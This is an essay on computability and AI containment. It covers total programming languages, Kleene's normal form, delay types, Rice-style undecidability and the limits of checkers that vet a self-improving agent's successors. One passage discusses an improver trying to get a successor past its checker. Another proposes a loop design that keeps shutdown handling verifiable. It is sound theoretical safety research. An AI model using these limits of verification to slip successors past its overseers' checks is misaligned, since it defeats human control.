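All of this matters less if general intelligence requires an unrestricted language. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that it does. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. To apply this proof to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program. They reject restricted classes of programs on the grounds that epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for such programs, and that a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input.

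The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that engineers verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable. It argues that people could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines, because "The problems we face and are interested in are not arbitrary." CSER accepts that a complex system could still be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

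CSER has the stronger logical argument. Writing superintelligent machines in Turing-complete languages, as Alfonseca and colleagues also say they are, doesn't make the machines universal. A pocket calculator's software may be written in such a language and still do only arithmetic. The claim that hard practical problems require a universal machine is an assumption, and later work has done little to support it. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) base a similar impossibility argument on expressive power that they call "presumably necessary" for general intelligence.

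However, the restriction limits what an agent can do. As Pérez-Acle notes, present AI agents write programs and submit them to be run. An agent barred from running arbitrary subroutines would lose this ability unless it wrote those programs in a restricted language too.

### Finite memory and the cost of checking

Another reply to the premise is that physical computers and human brains have finite memory, so none is strictly Turing-complete. If general intelligence required strict Turing-completeness, nothing could have it. Questions about what a machine with finite memory will do are also decidable in principle.

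The reply is that a finite machine may still be impossible to check in practice. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, but around 10^44 of them. Pérez-Acle makes the point precise with a program that runs a checker on itself to predict whether it will perform a forbidden act within T steps, then does the opposite. If the checker answers early enough for the program to do this, the answer is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor under standard assumptions about the machine. For programs with m bits of memory, the checking time can grow as 2^m, and the checker must use roughly m bits or more.

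In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. Only the checker that ran each program for the full time allowed was always right. Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. The worst case therefore matters most if an improver is trying to get a successor past its checker.

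Verification can also be hard in the worst case for systems that always halt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two simplified transformers are equivalent can require memory exponential in their size. Großmann, who doubts that anyone can solve alignment in general, acknowledges that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

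The rejoinder works against anyone who relies on finite memory alone. It is weaker against a restriction on program text, because the time needed to recognize a LOOP program depends on the length of its text, not the number of states it can reach. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker need not classify every program if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. The verifier in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way. It accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

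## The view that total steps inside an unbounded loop lose no computation

Some programming language researchers deny that a total language gives up any computations, though both sides of this dispute assume it does. McBride (2015) argues in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* that advocates of total languages make "a false confession" when they concede that guaranteed halting means giving up Turing-completeness. In a total language, a programmer who writes a function from A to B promises a B for every A. McBride proposes keeping the program but weakening the promise, so that for every A the function returns a description of a computation that may or may not produce a B. The function always returns this description, even if carrying out the computation would take forever.

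### One search around a primitive recursive test

The mathematical basis for this view is Stephen Kleene's normal form theorem of 1936. It covers every computable function, including functions that have no value on some inputs because their programs loop there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, each such function f has a number e such that, for every input n,

```
f(n) ≃ u(μs T(e, n, s))
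```

The parts are as follows:

- e is a number that encodes a program for f.
- s is a number that encodes a possible record of a whole computation, line by line.
- T(e, n, s) is true if s is a correct and complete record of running program e on input n.
- μs stands for the smallest s that makes this true. Finding it takes an open-ended search, which never ends if there is no such s.
- u extracts the result from the last line of the record.
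- ≃ means that the two sides have the same value or that neither has one.

Both T and u are primitive recursive. A record has finite length, so a program needs only loops with limits set in advance to check that each line follows from the earlier ones. T and u are the same for every f, and only e changes. A LOOP program can therefore do everything except continue the search without a preset limit.

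Take a function that halves even numbers and loops on odd ones:

```
half 0       = 0
half 1       = half 1
half (n + 2) = 1 + half n
```

On input 4, the record runs from half 4 to 1 + half 2, then to 1 + (1 + half 0), and ends at 2. T accepts the number that encodes this record, and u returns 2. On input 3, the calculation reaches 1 + half 1 and stays there, so no complete record exists. T rejects every s in finite time, so the search goes on forever.

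Nobody would run programs by trying every number as a record, but there is a practical version of the same idea. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, starts from a total function g that takes a value of type A and returns either a final answer or another value of type A to try next. A separate rule applies g again and again until an answer appears. Capretta shows that a small language with data types, functions and definition by cases becomes Turing-complete with this one rule. For a Turing machine, g carries out a single step. For half, g can work on pairs (n, k), where k counts the twos subtracted so far:

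```
g (0, k)     = answer k
g (1, k)     = continue with (1, k)
g (n + 2, k) = continue with (n, k + 1)
```

Applying g repeatedly from (4, 0) gives (2, 1), then (0, 2), then the answer 2. From (3, 0), it gives (1, 1) forever. g contains no recursion, and every call to it halts.

### Recursive calls as requests

Turning every program into a step function by hand is laborious. McBride's construction keeps the recursive equations but treats each recursive call as a request for a value, to be answered in a way that someone chooses later. A computation becomes a piece of data in one of two forms, which in simplified notation are:

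```
Return x
Ask s k
```

`Return x` is a finished computation with result x. `Ask s k` requests the function's value at s, and k is a function that takes the answer and gives the rest of the computation. The halving program becomes:

```
half 0       = Return 0
half 1       = Ask 1 (λa. Return a)
half (n + 2) = Ask n (λa. Return (1 + a))
```

The name `half` no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the definition isn't recursive and Agda's termination checker accepts it. Given 4, the function immediately returns an instruction to ask for the value at 2 and add 1 to the answer. It describes how to expand one call, but not how or whether the request is answered.

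The same form can express nested calls, where one answer determines the next request. McBride's example is fusc, a roundabout way of returning one's input:

```
fusc 0       = 0
fusc (n + 1) = 1 + fusc (fusc n)
```

Agda rejects this definition because the outer call is on fusc n, which is not visibly a part of n + 1. As a set of requests, it is unobjectionable:

```
fusc 0       = Return 0
fusc (n + 1) = Ask n (λa. Ask a (λb. Return (1 + b)))
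```

McBride also writes an evaluator for the untyped lambda calculus in this style. That calculus is Turing-complete, so a total language can express an interpreter for a language that is not total, if the interpreter returns requests instead of guaranteed values. McBride admits that the code is ugly, since every intermediate answer needs a name, but he expects compilers could translate ordinary recursive equations into it.

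To run such a program, someone has to choose how to handle a request. McBride proves that a rule for a single request determines how to treat the whole computation, and he describes three such rules.

### Running with fuel

The simplest rule uses fuel, which McBride calls petrol. Each unit of fuel pays for one round of expansion, in which the program replaces its outstanding requests with the function's own instructions for those inputs. When the fuel runs out, the program returns the result if it has one and otherwise reports failure. For half 4, this gives:

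```
fuel 0:  Ask for half 2, then add 1    no answer
fuel 1:  Ask for half 0, then add 2    no answer
fuel 2:  Return 2                      answer 2
```

For half 3, the program still has to compute half 1 no matter how much fuel it gets. The fuelled program is primitive recursive, so it always halts, and adding fuel never removes an answer. But a failure is ambiguous, because a run that needed one more unit of fuel looks the same as one that would never have ended.

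Agda can evaluate expressions that still have gaps in them, so a user can leave the amount of fuel blank and fill it in one unit at a time for as long as they like. McBride finds this amusing, but it is also his main argument, because running a program always takes a machine and someone willing to keep it switched on, as well as a language. He concedes that a pedant could still call the language Turing-incomplete because the system around it does the open-ended part, but he thinks this only shows that one should say how programs run before classifying their language.

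The objection that the unbounded loop lies outside the total language matters more for a self-improving system than for a human programmer. If the loop is outside the language, then part of the system is too, and a checker that examines only total programs has not examined that part.

### Running as a stream of steps

Capretta's delay type makes it unnecessary to choose an amount of fuel. A delayed value has one of two forms:

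```
now a      (the answer a)
later d    (one more step, then the delayed value d)
```

The number of steps can be infinite, because a program computes each layer only when something needs it. If each request takes one step, `half 4` becomes `later (later (now 2))`, and `half 3` becomes `later (later (later ...))`, which continues forever.

Capretta explains that a type whose values are either an answer or a marker for "never ends" would not work in place of the delay type. A program can always determine which of two forms a value has, so a function that returned such values for arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem. With the delay type, a program can inspect only the next layer. Abel and Chapman (2014) note in *Normalization by Evaluation in the Delay Monad* that however many steps have gone by, the program can't determine whether an answer is coming. Likewise, Capretta's logic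 cannot prove that every delayed value either produces an answer or runs forever, although it can prove that a value with no answer runs forever.

Capretta shows that every computable function on the natural numbers has a version of this kind. For example, an unbounded search adds one `later` for each number that fails the test and ends with `now` at the first number that passes.

The number of steps before an answer is usually irrelevant, so Capretta treats two delayed values as equal if they lead to the same answer or if neither leads to any. *Partiality, Revisited* (2016) describes a type with this equality built in and proves it equivalent to Capretta's version under a weak form of the axiom of choice. The step count is sometimes useful, though. Capretta defines an operation that runs two delayed computations side by side and returns whichever answer arrives first, so a program can start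 two searches of unknown length without having to choose between them.

Another advantage, McBride points out, is that a delayed computation must keep returning control to whatever is running it, which can then resume it or stop. He compares this to a program that obeys control-C, the usual keyboard command for interrupting a run. Practical programs also read input, fail and make random choices, and these effects do not always combine well with delay. *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages* (2023) proves which kinds of effect combine with delay in a standard way and which do not.

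### Running only where a proof of termination exists

In the method of Bove and Capretta (2005), in *Modelling general recursion in type theory*, a program runs only on inputs for which someone has proved that it halts. The recursive equations themselves determine what needs proving. For half, they give three rules:

- 0 is in the domain.
- n + 2 is in the domain if n is.
- 1 is in the domain if 1 is.

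An input is in the domain only if one can derive its membership in finitely many steps. The first two rules yield 0, 2, 4 and so on. The rule for 1 can never apply, so no odd number is in the domain. The total version of half takes two inputs, a number and a proof that the number is in the domain. The proof for 4 is a chain through 0, 2 and 4, and each recursive call removes one link. *Bove-Capretta, Reloaded* describes this as recursion over the program's call graph, the record of which calls lead to which, instead of over its input. In Anton Setzer's general description, an input belongs to the domain, roughly, if no endless chain of calls starts there.

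Nested calls complicate the rules. For fusc, n + 1 is in the domain if both n and the value fusc n are, so one has to define the domain and the function's values together. A short induction then proves that fusc n is defined and equals n for every n. If this holds for n, both calls made for n + 1 are calls on n, both return n, and the result is n + 1. With this proof, fusc becomes an ordinary total function.

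McBride's contribution is to generate the domain rules automatically from the requests, so the programmer only has to supply the proof. The proof adds no runtime overhead because it does not affect the result, so a compiler can discard it and run the original recursive equations.

Capretta regards the need for a proof before every use as the method's drawback, and he prefers the delay type because a program can apply a delayed function to any input. Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, uses a compromise between the two, which Krauss describes in *Recursive Definitions of Monadic Functions*. A user may write half 3 without a proof but can use the recursive equation only for inputs in the domain, so the value of half 3 may be unknown or meaningless. *Partiality and recursion in interactive theorem provers*, a survey by Bove, Krauss and Sozeau (2014), classifies these three techniques and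 many others.

A programmer can also start with the weaker guarantee and prove termination later. Abel and Chapman wrote an evaluator for the simply typed lambda calculus whose type allowed it to run forever, then proved that it always returns a result. This approach would suit an improver that has a promising candidate but no termination proof yet. It won't always work because, as McBride accepts, every total language has some programs that always halt but can't be proved to halt in that language.

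### Codata and productivity

Turner introduced codata for programs that are not supposed to end. An operating system, on his account, is a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and both streams may be infinite. Capretta's delayed values are codata, and so are these streams:

```
codata Stream = Nat <> Stream

ones = 1 <> ones

fibs = f 0 1
f a b = a <> f b (a + b)
```

The operator `<>` puts a number at the front of a stream, so fibs begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. Turner's rule for codata mirrors his rule for recursion but restricts the output instead of the input. A function that produces codata may call itself on any input, even one that keeps growing, as in f, but each call must come directly after a piece of output.

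The rule guarantees productivity, so any finite portion of the output appears after a finite amount of work. For a process meant to keep running, this takes the place of halting. In *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded* (2007), a mailing-list discussion, McBride answers the objection that operating systems shouldn't terminate by saying that "an operating system is supposed to remain responsive."

Turner keeps data and codata strictly apart. He forbids ordinary recursion over codata because, for example, a function that adds up all the numbers in a list would never finish on an infinite stream.

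Productivity can be as hard to establish as halting. The sieve of Eratosthenes lists the primes by repeatedly crossing out multiples. After each prime, the program has to search for the next number not crossed out, and its code doesn't show that this search will end. Turner had to add a bound on the distance to the next prime. Such bounds exist (there is always a prime between n and 2n for n above 1), but finding one takes number theory. Agda's newer method, sized types, is more flexible than Turner's rule. It tracks how much output each call has to supply, so a call doesn't have to come directly after a piece of output.

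How useful productivity is depends on what counts as output. The delayed value of `half 3` is productive, since it produces another `later` whenever one is requested. A system that reported "still working" forever would also be productive. If the output is a stream of answers to users, productivity guarantees that every user gets an answer. But a search for a better successor can be productive by outputting steps forever without succeeding.

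### An improver that takes total steps

These ideas suggest a design for agents, including agents that replace their own code. The agent consists of a fixed outer loop and a current program from a total class. In each round:

1. The loop runs the current program on the latest input. The program returns an action and, if it has one, the text of a proposed successor.
2. The checker tests whether the proposed successor belongs to the class.
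3. The loop installs the successor if it passes and otherwise keeps the current program.

Then the next round begins. Every round ends, because the program and the checker both halt, but the run as a whole has no limit. The loop must stay outside the class because it has to run any program in the class, and Turner points out that no program in a total language can run every program in that language. The loop must also be out of the successors' reach, or a successor could replace it.

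People can prove properties of the whole run even if it never ends. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every round preserves. By induction, it holds after any number of rounds. "The current program belongs to the class" is an invariant of this design, because the loop installs only programs that pass the check. Similarly, suppose the agent starts with a budget of 100, and the loop pays for each action only if the remaining balance covers the cost. Total spending then never exceeds 100, and proving this requires no knowledge of the successors the agent writes.

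As with the output filter of Melo and colleagues, the limit would hold even if a program looped forever in the middle of a round, and totality only adds a guarantee that the next round will start.

Turner's method for proving two infinite streams equal could help prove stronger claims about a particular successor. The method is to show that the first items agree and that the remaining streams are again a pair of the same kind. An improver could use it to prove that a faster successor will always give the same responses as the old program, by showing that the two match for one round and that the match carries over to the next.

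Whether the run ever reaches a given state is undecidable, by the same kind of argument that Alfonseca and colleagues use for harm. In each round, an agent can simulate one more step of an arbitrary program p and move to a state called "done" if p has halted. Each round is a simple total computation, but the agent reaches "done" if and only if p halts.

An invariant can sometimes show that the loop never reaches a disastrous state. Guaranteeing that it reaches a successful one requires a measure that shrinks every round, as in well-founded recursion, which amounts to a proof that the run up to that point terminates. The step counter of Melo and colleagues would make the whole run finite but would not guarantee success.

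McBride concludes that total and partial languages can do the same things and differ only in what programmers can promise. This is a persuasive reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, who require a superintelligent machine to be able to simulate any other machine, because an agent built from total steps can do that, given enough rounds. But the agent as a whole is then Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem applies to it again, although a checker can still guarantee that each round ends.

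The restriction still lets a designer control where endless computation can occur. A checker can require an ordinary total type for any code that must return a result, such as the code that responds to a shutdown command, and allow delayed results only in the search for a better successor. The loop can then advance the search by a few steps each round while the current program keeps responding. If a newly installed successor has not proposed a successor of its own after a set number of rounds, the loop can restore its predecessor, so a failed search need not end the chain of successors.

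## Whether guaranteed halting makes a program's behaviour decidable

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true for questions about one input but not for most questions about all inputs, and safety rules are usually about all inputs.

### Questions about one input

If a proposed successor always halts, an operator can find out how it would respond to a particular shutdown message by running it on that message in isolation. For example, whether a program returns 0 on input 0 is decidable for LOOP programs, which always halt, but undecidable for programs in general, by Rice's theorem.

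The same method covers any finite list of inputs, even one that depends on the program's own results. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) gives the example of running a LOOP program on 0 to get a number n, then asking whether its outputs on the inputs from 1 to n are all prime. This takes n + 1 runs, all of which end, though the check is as slow as the program.

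### Questions about every input

A typical safety rule forbids some output on any input. Let 1 stand for the forbidden output. To see that no checker can enforce even this rule exactly, take any machine M, start it on a fixed input, and define:

```
f(t) = 1, if M has halted within t steps
     = 0, otherwise
```

If M halts at its fifth step, f(0) to f(4) are 0 and every later value is 1. If M never halts, f is 0 everywhere. A LOOP program can compute f as follows, with t in register X:

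```
set up M's starting configuration
LOOP X
  carry out one step of M, unless M has already halted
END
return 1 if M has halted, otherwise 0
```

A LOOP program can carry out one step of M, since each step only looks up the current state and symbol in a finite table and makes a small change. So f is primitive recursive, and its program halts on every input whether or not M does. If a checker could decide whether any given LOOP program returns 0 on every input, it could also be used to decide whether any given machine halts, which no program can do.

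Questions of this kind can be hard even for ordinary LOOP programs. For example, a program could decode its input as four positive whole numbers a, b, c and k, return 1 if k is above 2 and a^k + b^k = c^k, and return 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it returns 0 on every input if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

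Equivalence, whether two programs compute the same function, is undecidable for the same reason. The program that always returns 0 is a LOOP program, so an equivalence checker could determine whether M halts by comparing f with that program. An improver that rewrites its own code to run faster therefore has no general test for whether the new version behaves like the old one, and needs an argument about the particular rewrite.

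Restricting a successor's inputs does not make its behaviour decidable if infinitely many inputs remain. Matos proves that whether a primitive recursive function returns 0 on any permitted input is decidable if and only if the set of permitted inputs is finite. Suppose the successor will receive only odd numbers. For any LOOP program u, one can write another that halves its input, rounds down and runs u on the result. On input 2x + 1 the new program returns u(x), so its behaviour on odd numbers is as hard to predict as u's behaviour on all numbers.

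Checking the outputs in less detail doesn't help either. If a monitor reports only whether each output is even or odd, it is still undecidable whether the monitor will ever report an even one. Another of Matos's theorems shows that the question is decidable only if the monitor gives the same report for every possible output, which makes it useless.

### What the guarantee does improve

Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable, meaning that a program can eventually confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a LOOP program ever returns 1 is semi-decidable, because one can run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on until it returns 1. Whether it returns 0 on every input is the reverse case, because the same search will eventually find a nonzero output if there is one, but can never confirm that there are none.

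Matos asks the same questions about primitive recursive functions and partial recursive functions, which are all the computable functions, including those with no value on some inputs. The table shows which answers a program can always confirm in finite time.

| Question | Primitive recursive | Partial recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Is f(0) = 0? | yes and no | yes only |
| Does f have a value on every input? | yes and no (always yes) | neither |
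| Does f ever return 0? | yes only | yes only |
| Is f zero everywhere? | no only | neither |
| Are f and g the same function? | no only | neither |
| Does f avoid returning the same value twice? | no only | no only |
| Does f return 0 for infinitely many inputs? | neither | neither |
| Does f return every number at some point? | neither | neither |

If two programs are total, running both on each input in turn will reveal any difference between them after finitely many runs. With arbitrary programs, one may have returned 5 on some input while the other is still running, and the second may yet return 5 or may never do so. An improver restricted to total programs could therefore keep its predecessor's code and eventually find any difference between the two versions, but it could never conclude from these tests that they were equivalent.

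Matos measures these differences with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies a question by how many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" are needed to state it. For a primitive recursive f, "f is zero everywhere" means that for every x, f(x) = 0. For a partial recursive f, it means that for every x there is a number of steps after which the program returns 0. If halting is guaranteed, the question no longer needs "there is", but it still needs "for every".

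The guarantee makes no difference to the last two questions in the table. Suppose f(d) is 0 on each day d when a system backs up its data. However long one watches, the backups could still stop, and after any gap they could resume.

### What a program's text adds to its outputs

If successors are LOOP programs, a checker that reads their text can sometimes decide more about their behaviour than one that only runs them. Matos had conjectured that anything decidable about a primitive recursive function from its LOOP program is also decidable by evaluating the function on chosen inputs, but an example by Mathieu Hoyrup shows that this is false.

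For a list of numbers v, let K(v) be the length in characters of the shortest LOOP program whose outputs on 0, 1, 2 and so on begin with v. One can compute K(v) by trying LOOP programs in order of length until one works. Every trial run ends, and the search ends too, because some program simply has the list written into it. (The corresponding measure for unrestricted programs, Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable.)

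Another question is whether, for every n, the first n outputs of f have K at most n + 1,000. It covers infinitely many n, but a checker with a 1,500-character program for f only has to look at n below 500, because from 500 on the limit is at least 1,500 characters and the program itself meets it. Someone who could only evaluate f could never confirm a yes, because whatever f has returned so far, its next output could be a number so large and irregular that no program within the limit produces it.

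Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proves that a program's text reveals nothing beyond this sort of thing. All the decidable and semi-decidable properties of primitive recursive functions come from two basic kinds, which Hoyrup's later conference paper, *The decidable properties of subrecursive functions*, summarizes as follows:

- The function takes particular values on a finite set of inputs. An example is f(0) = 5.
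- Every finite part of the function is compressible to some extent. The limit of n + 1,000 characters is an example.

A property is semi-decidable if and only if some algorithm can list combinations of these conditions such that a function has the property exactly when it satisfies at least one combination on the list. For example, "f returns 0 somewhere" is semi-decidable because an algorithm can list f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0, f(2) = 0 and so on. It is not decidable, because no algorithm can produce such a list for its opposite, "f never returns 0".

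The proof shows that anything a checker can confirm about a function f from the text of a LOOP program computing it can also be confirmed from f's values and an upper bound on the program's length. Someone with only the values and the bound can list every LOOP program up to that length, then run the checker on each one while discarding any whose outputs differ from f's. They can conclude that f has the property once every program on the list has either passed the check or been discarded. This eventually happens if f has the property, but never if f lacks it, because the program that computes f is then neither passed nor discarded.

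The theorem applies to any class of total functions for which an algorithm can list programs and run them. Hoyrup mentions the functions computable in polynomial time and those provably total in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Moving to a faster or more expressive total language therefore leaves a checker with the same two kinds of property.

This is of little use to someone who wants to check successors, since a test on finitely many inputs gives little information about the rest, and compressibility is not a property one would usually want in a successor. A checker can still confirm a property from the program's text in some cases. Matos notes that the depth of a program's loops sometimes suffices to show that its output eventually stays below a given function, even though the depth does not decide the question in general.

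### How simple programs must be before equivalence is decidable

Meyer and Ritchie classify LOOP programs by how deeply their loops are nested. Lₙ contains the programs with loops nested at most n deep, so L₁ allows loops but no loop inside another. Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, gives an algorithm for deciding whether two L₁ programs are equivalent, proves that none exists for L₂, and finds the same "barrier of unsolvability" for several other questions.

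Programs in L₁ can add, subtract a constant, and divide by a constant. This one halves X, rounding down, if A and B start at 0:

```
LOOP X
  T = A
  T = T + 1
  A = B
  B = T
END
```

Each round moves B into A and puts the old A plus one into B. With 5 in X, the pair (A, B) goes through (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 3), so the answer in A is 2. L₁ programs cannot multiply one input by another, because their running time, and so their output, grows at most in proportion to the largest input.

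Multiplication is close to the point where decidability fails. Beck, in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*, adds an instruction to L₁ that subtracts one from a register and shows that equivalence remains decidable. The method is to translate programs into Presburger arithmetic, which makes statements about whole numbers using addition but not multiplication, and for which an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true. If Beck also adds an instruction for the sum of two registers, equivalence becomes undecidable. With that instruction, a single loop can multiply X by Y, starting from 0 in Z:

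```
LOOP X
  Z = Z + Y
END
```

Because programs can now evaluate polynomials, deciding whether two programs are equivalent is as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Any such equation can be written as p = q, with no minus signs on either side, and a program can return 0 if p and q are equal on its inputs and 1 otherwise. The equation has no solution exactly when this program is equivalent to one that always returns 1. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether a solution exists.

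The answer may be easy for a particular equation. For example, x² + 1 = 3y has no solution, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so x² + 1 leaves 1 or 2. The undecidability argument applies to L₂ without any new instructions, since two nested loops are enough to multiply and to do the subtraction needed to compare p with q.

Requiring successors to run quickly or have small outputs does not make equivalence decidable. Beck proves it undecidable even for classes of functions that grow at most linearly. Meyer and Ritchie also prove that, for programs in L₃ and every deeper class, no algorithm can determine whether a program's running time would fit the bounds for one less level of nesting. For example, a deeply nested block never runs if it is inside a loop whose register is always 0. A checker can look for obvious cases like this one, but it will miss infinitely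 many others.

Beck describes one exception, an artificial language for the primitive recursive functions in which equivalence is decidable. An algorithm works through all definitions of primitive recursive functions in parallel and adds a definition to a list once it has found, for each earlier definition, an input on which the two functions differ. Each function ends up with exactly one definition on the list. The programs of the language are positions on this list, so two programs are equivalent only if they are the same number. Beck considers such languages somewhat pathological, and an improver could hardly use this one. Given a LOOP program, it would have no general way to find the corresponding number, because such a method would decide equivalence for LOOP programs.

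Finite automata are a more natural case in which nearly everything is decidable. An automaton has a fixed, finite set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. When the string ends, the automaton accepts or rejects it according to the state it is in.

To compare two automata with 10 and 12 states, one feeds both the same symbols and records which of the 120 possible pairs of states they can reach together. If no reachable pair has one automaton accepting and the other rejecting, the two agree on every string, however long. The same kind of search can show that an automaton never enters a forbidden state after reading a stop signal. However, an automaton has no memory apart from its state, so it cannot check that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth.

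### The cost of checking finitely many inputs

Neural networks show that the decidability of a halting program's behaviour can depend on the set of inputs considered. The encoder version of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, always halts because it has a fixed number of layers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide whether there is an input that such a network accepts, for encoders as theorists usually define them. The question is decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, as on real hardware, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, so the worst cases take more than polynomial time by any method.

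If every input has exactly L bits, the limit in Matos's theorem no longer applies, but an exhaustive check needs 2^L runs. At a billion runs per second, checking all 32-bit inputs takes about four seconds. Checking all 64-bit inputs, the length of eight characters of plain text, takes 585 years. A million machines in parallel could do that in about five hours, but each extra character multiplies the time by 256, so ten characters would take them 38 years. A prompt of 1,000 characters has about 10^2408 possible versions.

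Methods cleverer than trying every input often work, but probably none is fast in every case. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over its full set of inputs is NP-hard. The problem is hard because a network can compute "and", "or" and "not", so it can encode a logic puzzle and accept only the inputs that solve it. A checker that quickly determined whether any input makes the network accept would also quickly determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, which most computer scientists think no method can do.

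### One finite system and all finite systems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one fixed system does not settle the question for all finite systems at once. The objection rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the links that connect them. A sentence of first-order logic makes a claim about the structure using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object", such as "every computer has a link to another computer". A program can check a sentence in a given finite structure by going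 through the objects.

The proof starts from an arbitrary machine M and constructs a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run. In outline, the sentence has four parts:

1. The moments of time and the cells of M's tape are in order, each with a starting point.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting configuration.
3. Each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and cells that M does not write to stay the same.
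4. At some moment, M halts.

A halting run has a finite record, so some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts.

This argument is much the same as the one with f. One can number all the finite structures and let g(n) be 1 if structure n satisfies the sentence and 0 otherwise. Then g is primitive recursive, each of its values can be computed with a finite check, and g is zero everywhere exactly when M never halts.

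Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-improving system needs an answer for all finite structures, because the guarantee has to cover whatever configuration the system changes into next. This seems wrong if a checker inspects every successor before installing it. The checker then only has to answer a question about one finite system at a time, which it can do by exhaustive search. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for deciding in advance whether a rule will hold in every possible finite system. It does not rule out proving this for a particular rule, and it does not apply if the hardware has a maximum size, because there are then only finitely many configurations.

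The reply is stronger on how much computation checking requires. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one fixed finite structure against a specification can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. The specifications are formulas of partial fixed-point logic, which can apply an update rule repeatedly until nothing changes.

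The theorem behind this argument, that partial fixed-point logic corresponds exactly to PSPACE on ordered finite structures, does not quite support it. In the theorem, the formula is fixed and the structure grows, so the result describes how the difficulty of checking a specification grows with the size of the system. One system and one specification have just one answer, so PSPACE-hardness does not apply to them. The claim still holds if the structure stays fixed and the specifications grow, because evaluating long formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is" is PSPACE-hard even with only two objects.

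Gumbau Mezquita also overstates what follows if P differs from PSPACE, as most complexity theorists believe. The assumption implies that no method solves all these problems in polynomial time, but it does not establish his claim that no sub-exponential method exists.

Similar computational demands arise in established engineering practice. One example is model checking for linear temporal logic, which means checking a finite-state system against rules about its behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". Großmann notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The standard algorithms take time exponential in the length of the rule and proportional to the number of states. When the rule is short, the main difficulty is usually the number of states, which can double with every bit of memory.

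Gumbau Mezquita concludes from these results that no verifier for a highly expressive system can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier accepts no unsafe system, a complete one accepts every safe system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. An improver does not need completeness, though, if its checker rejects every successor that comes without a proof of safety.

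## Which functions a total language cannot express

If an algorithm can check whether a program belongs to a given class of total programs, one can construct a total computable function that no program in the class computes. The same construction shows that no program in the class can run all the others. Whether this matters to a self-improving system depends on what the missing functions are like.

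### The diagonal argument

Take a total language whose programs turn one whole number into another. Membership is checkable, so an algorithm can list all the programs as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Now define a function d:

```
d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1
```

To compute d(n), one finds program pₙ on the list, runs it on input n and adds one to the result. Every program on the list halts, so d is total. But no program on the list computes d, because d differs from each pₙ on input n.

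Suppose the list starts with programs for 0, x + 1, 2x and x²:

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p₁(x) = x + 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| p₂(x) = 2x | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| p₃(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Each value of d is one more than the bold number above it. No program further down the list computes d either. For example, if p₅₀ computed d, then p₅₀(50) would equal p₅₀(50) + 1, which is impossible.

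The language's interpreter is the function u(n, x) = pₙ(x), which takes the number of a program and an input and returns that program's output. If some program in the language computed u, another program could call it to compute u(n, n) + 1. This is d(n), and no program in the language computes d, so none computes u either. Turner treats this theorem as a corollary of the halting problem.

McBride (2003), in *on termination*, a message to a mailing list for the functional language Haskell, gives the same proof in a programmer's terms. He supposes that a total language contains a function eval, which runs a coded program on an input, and defines its "evil cousin":

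```
evil code = 1 + eval code code
```

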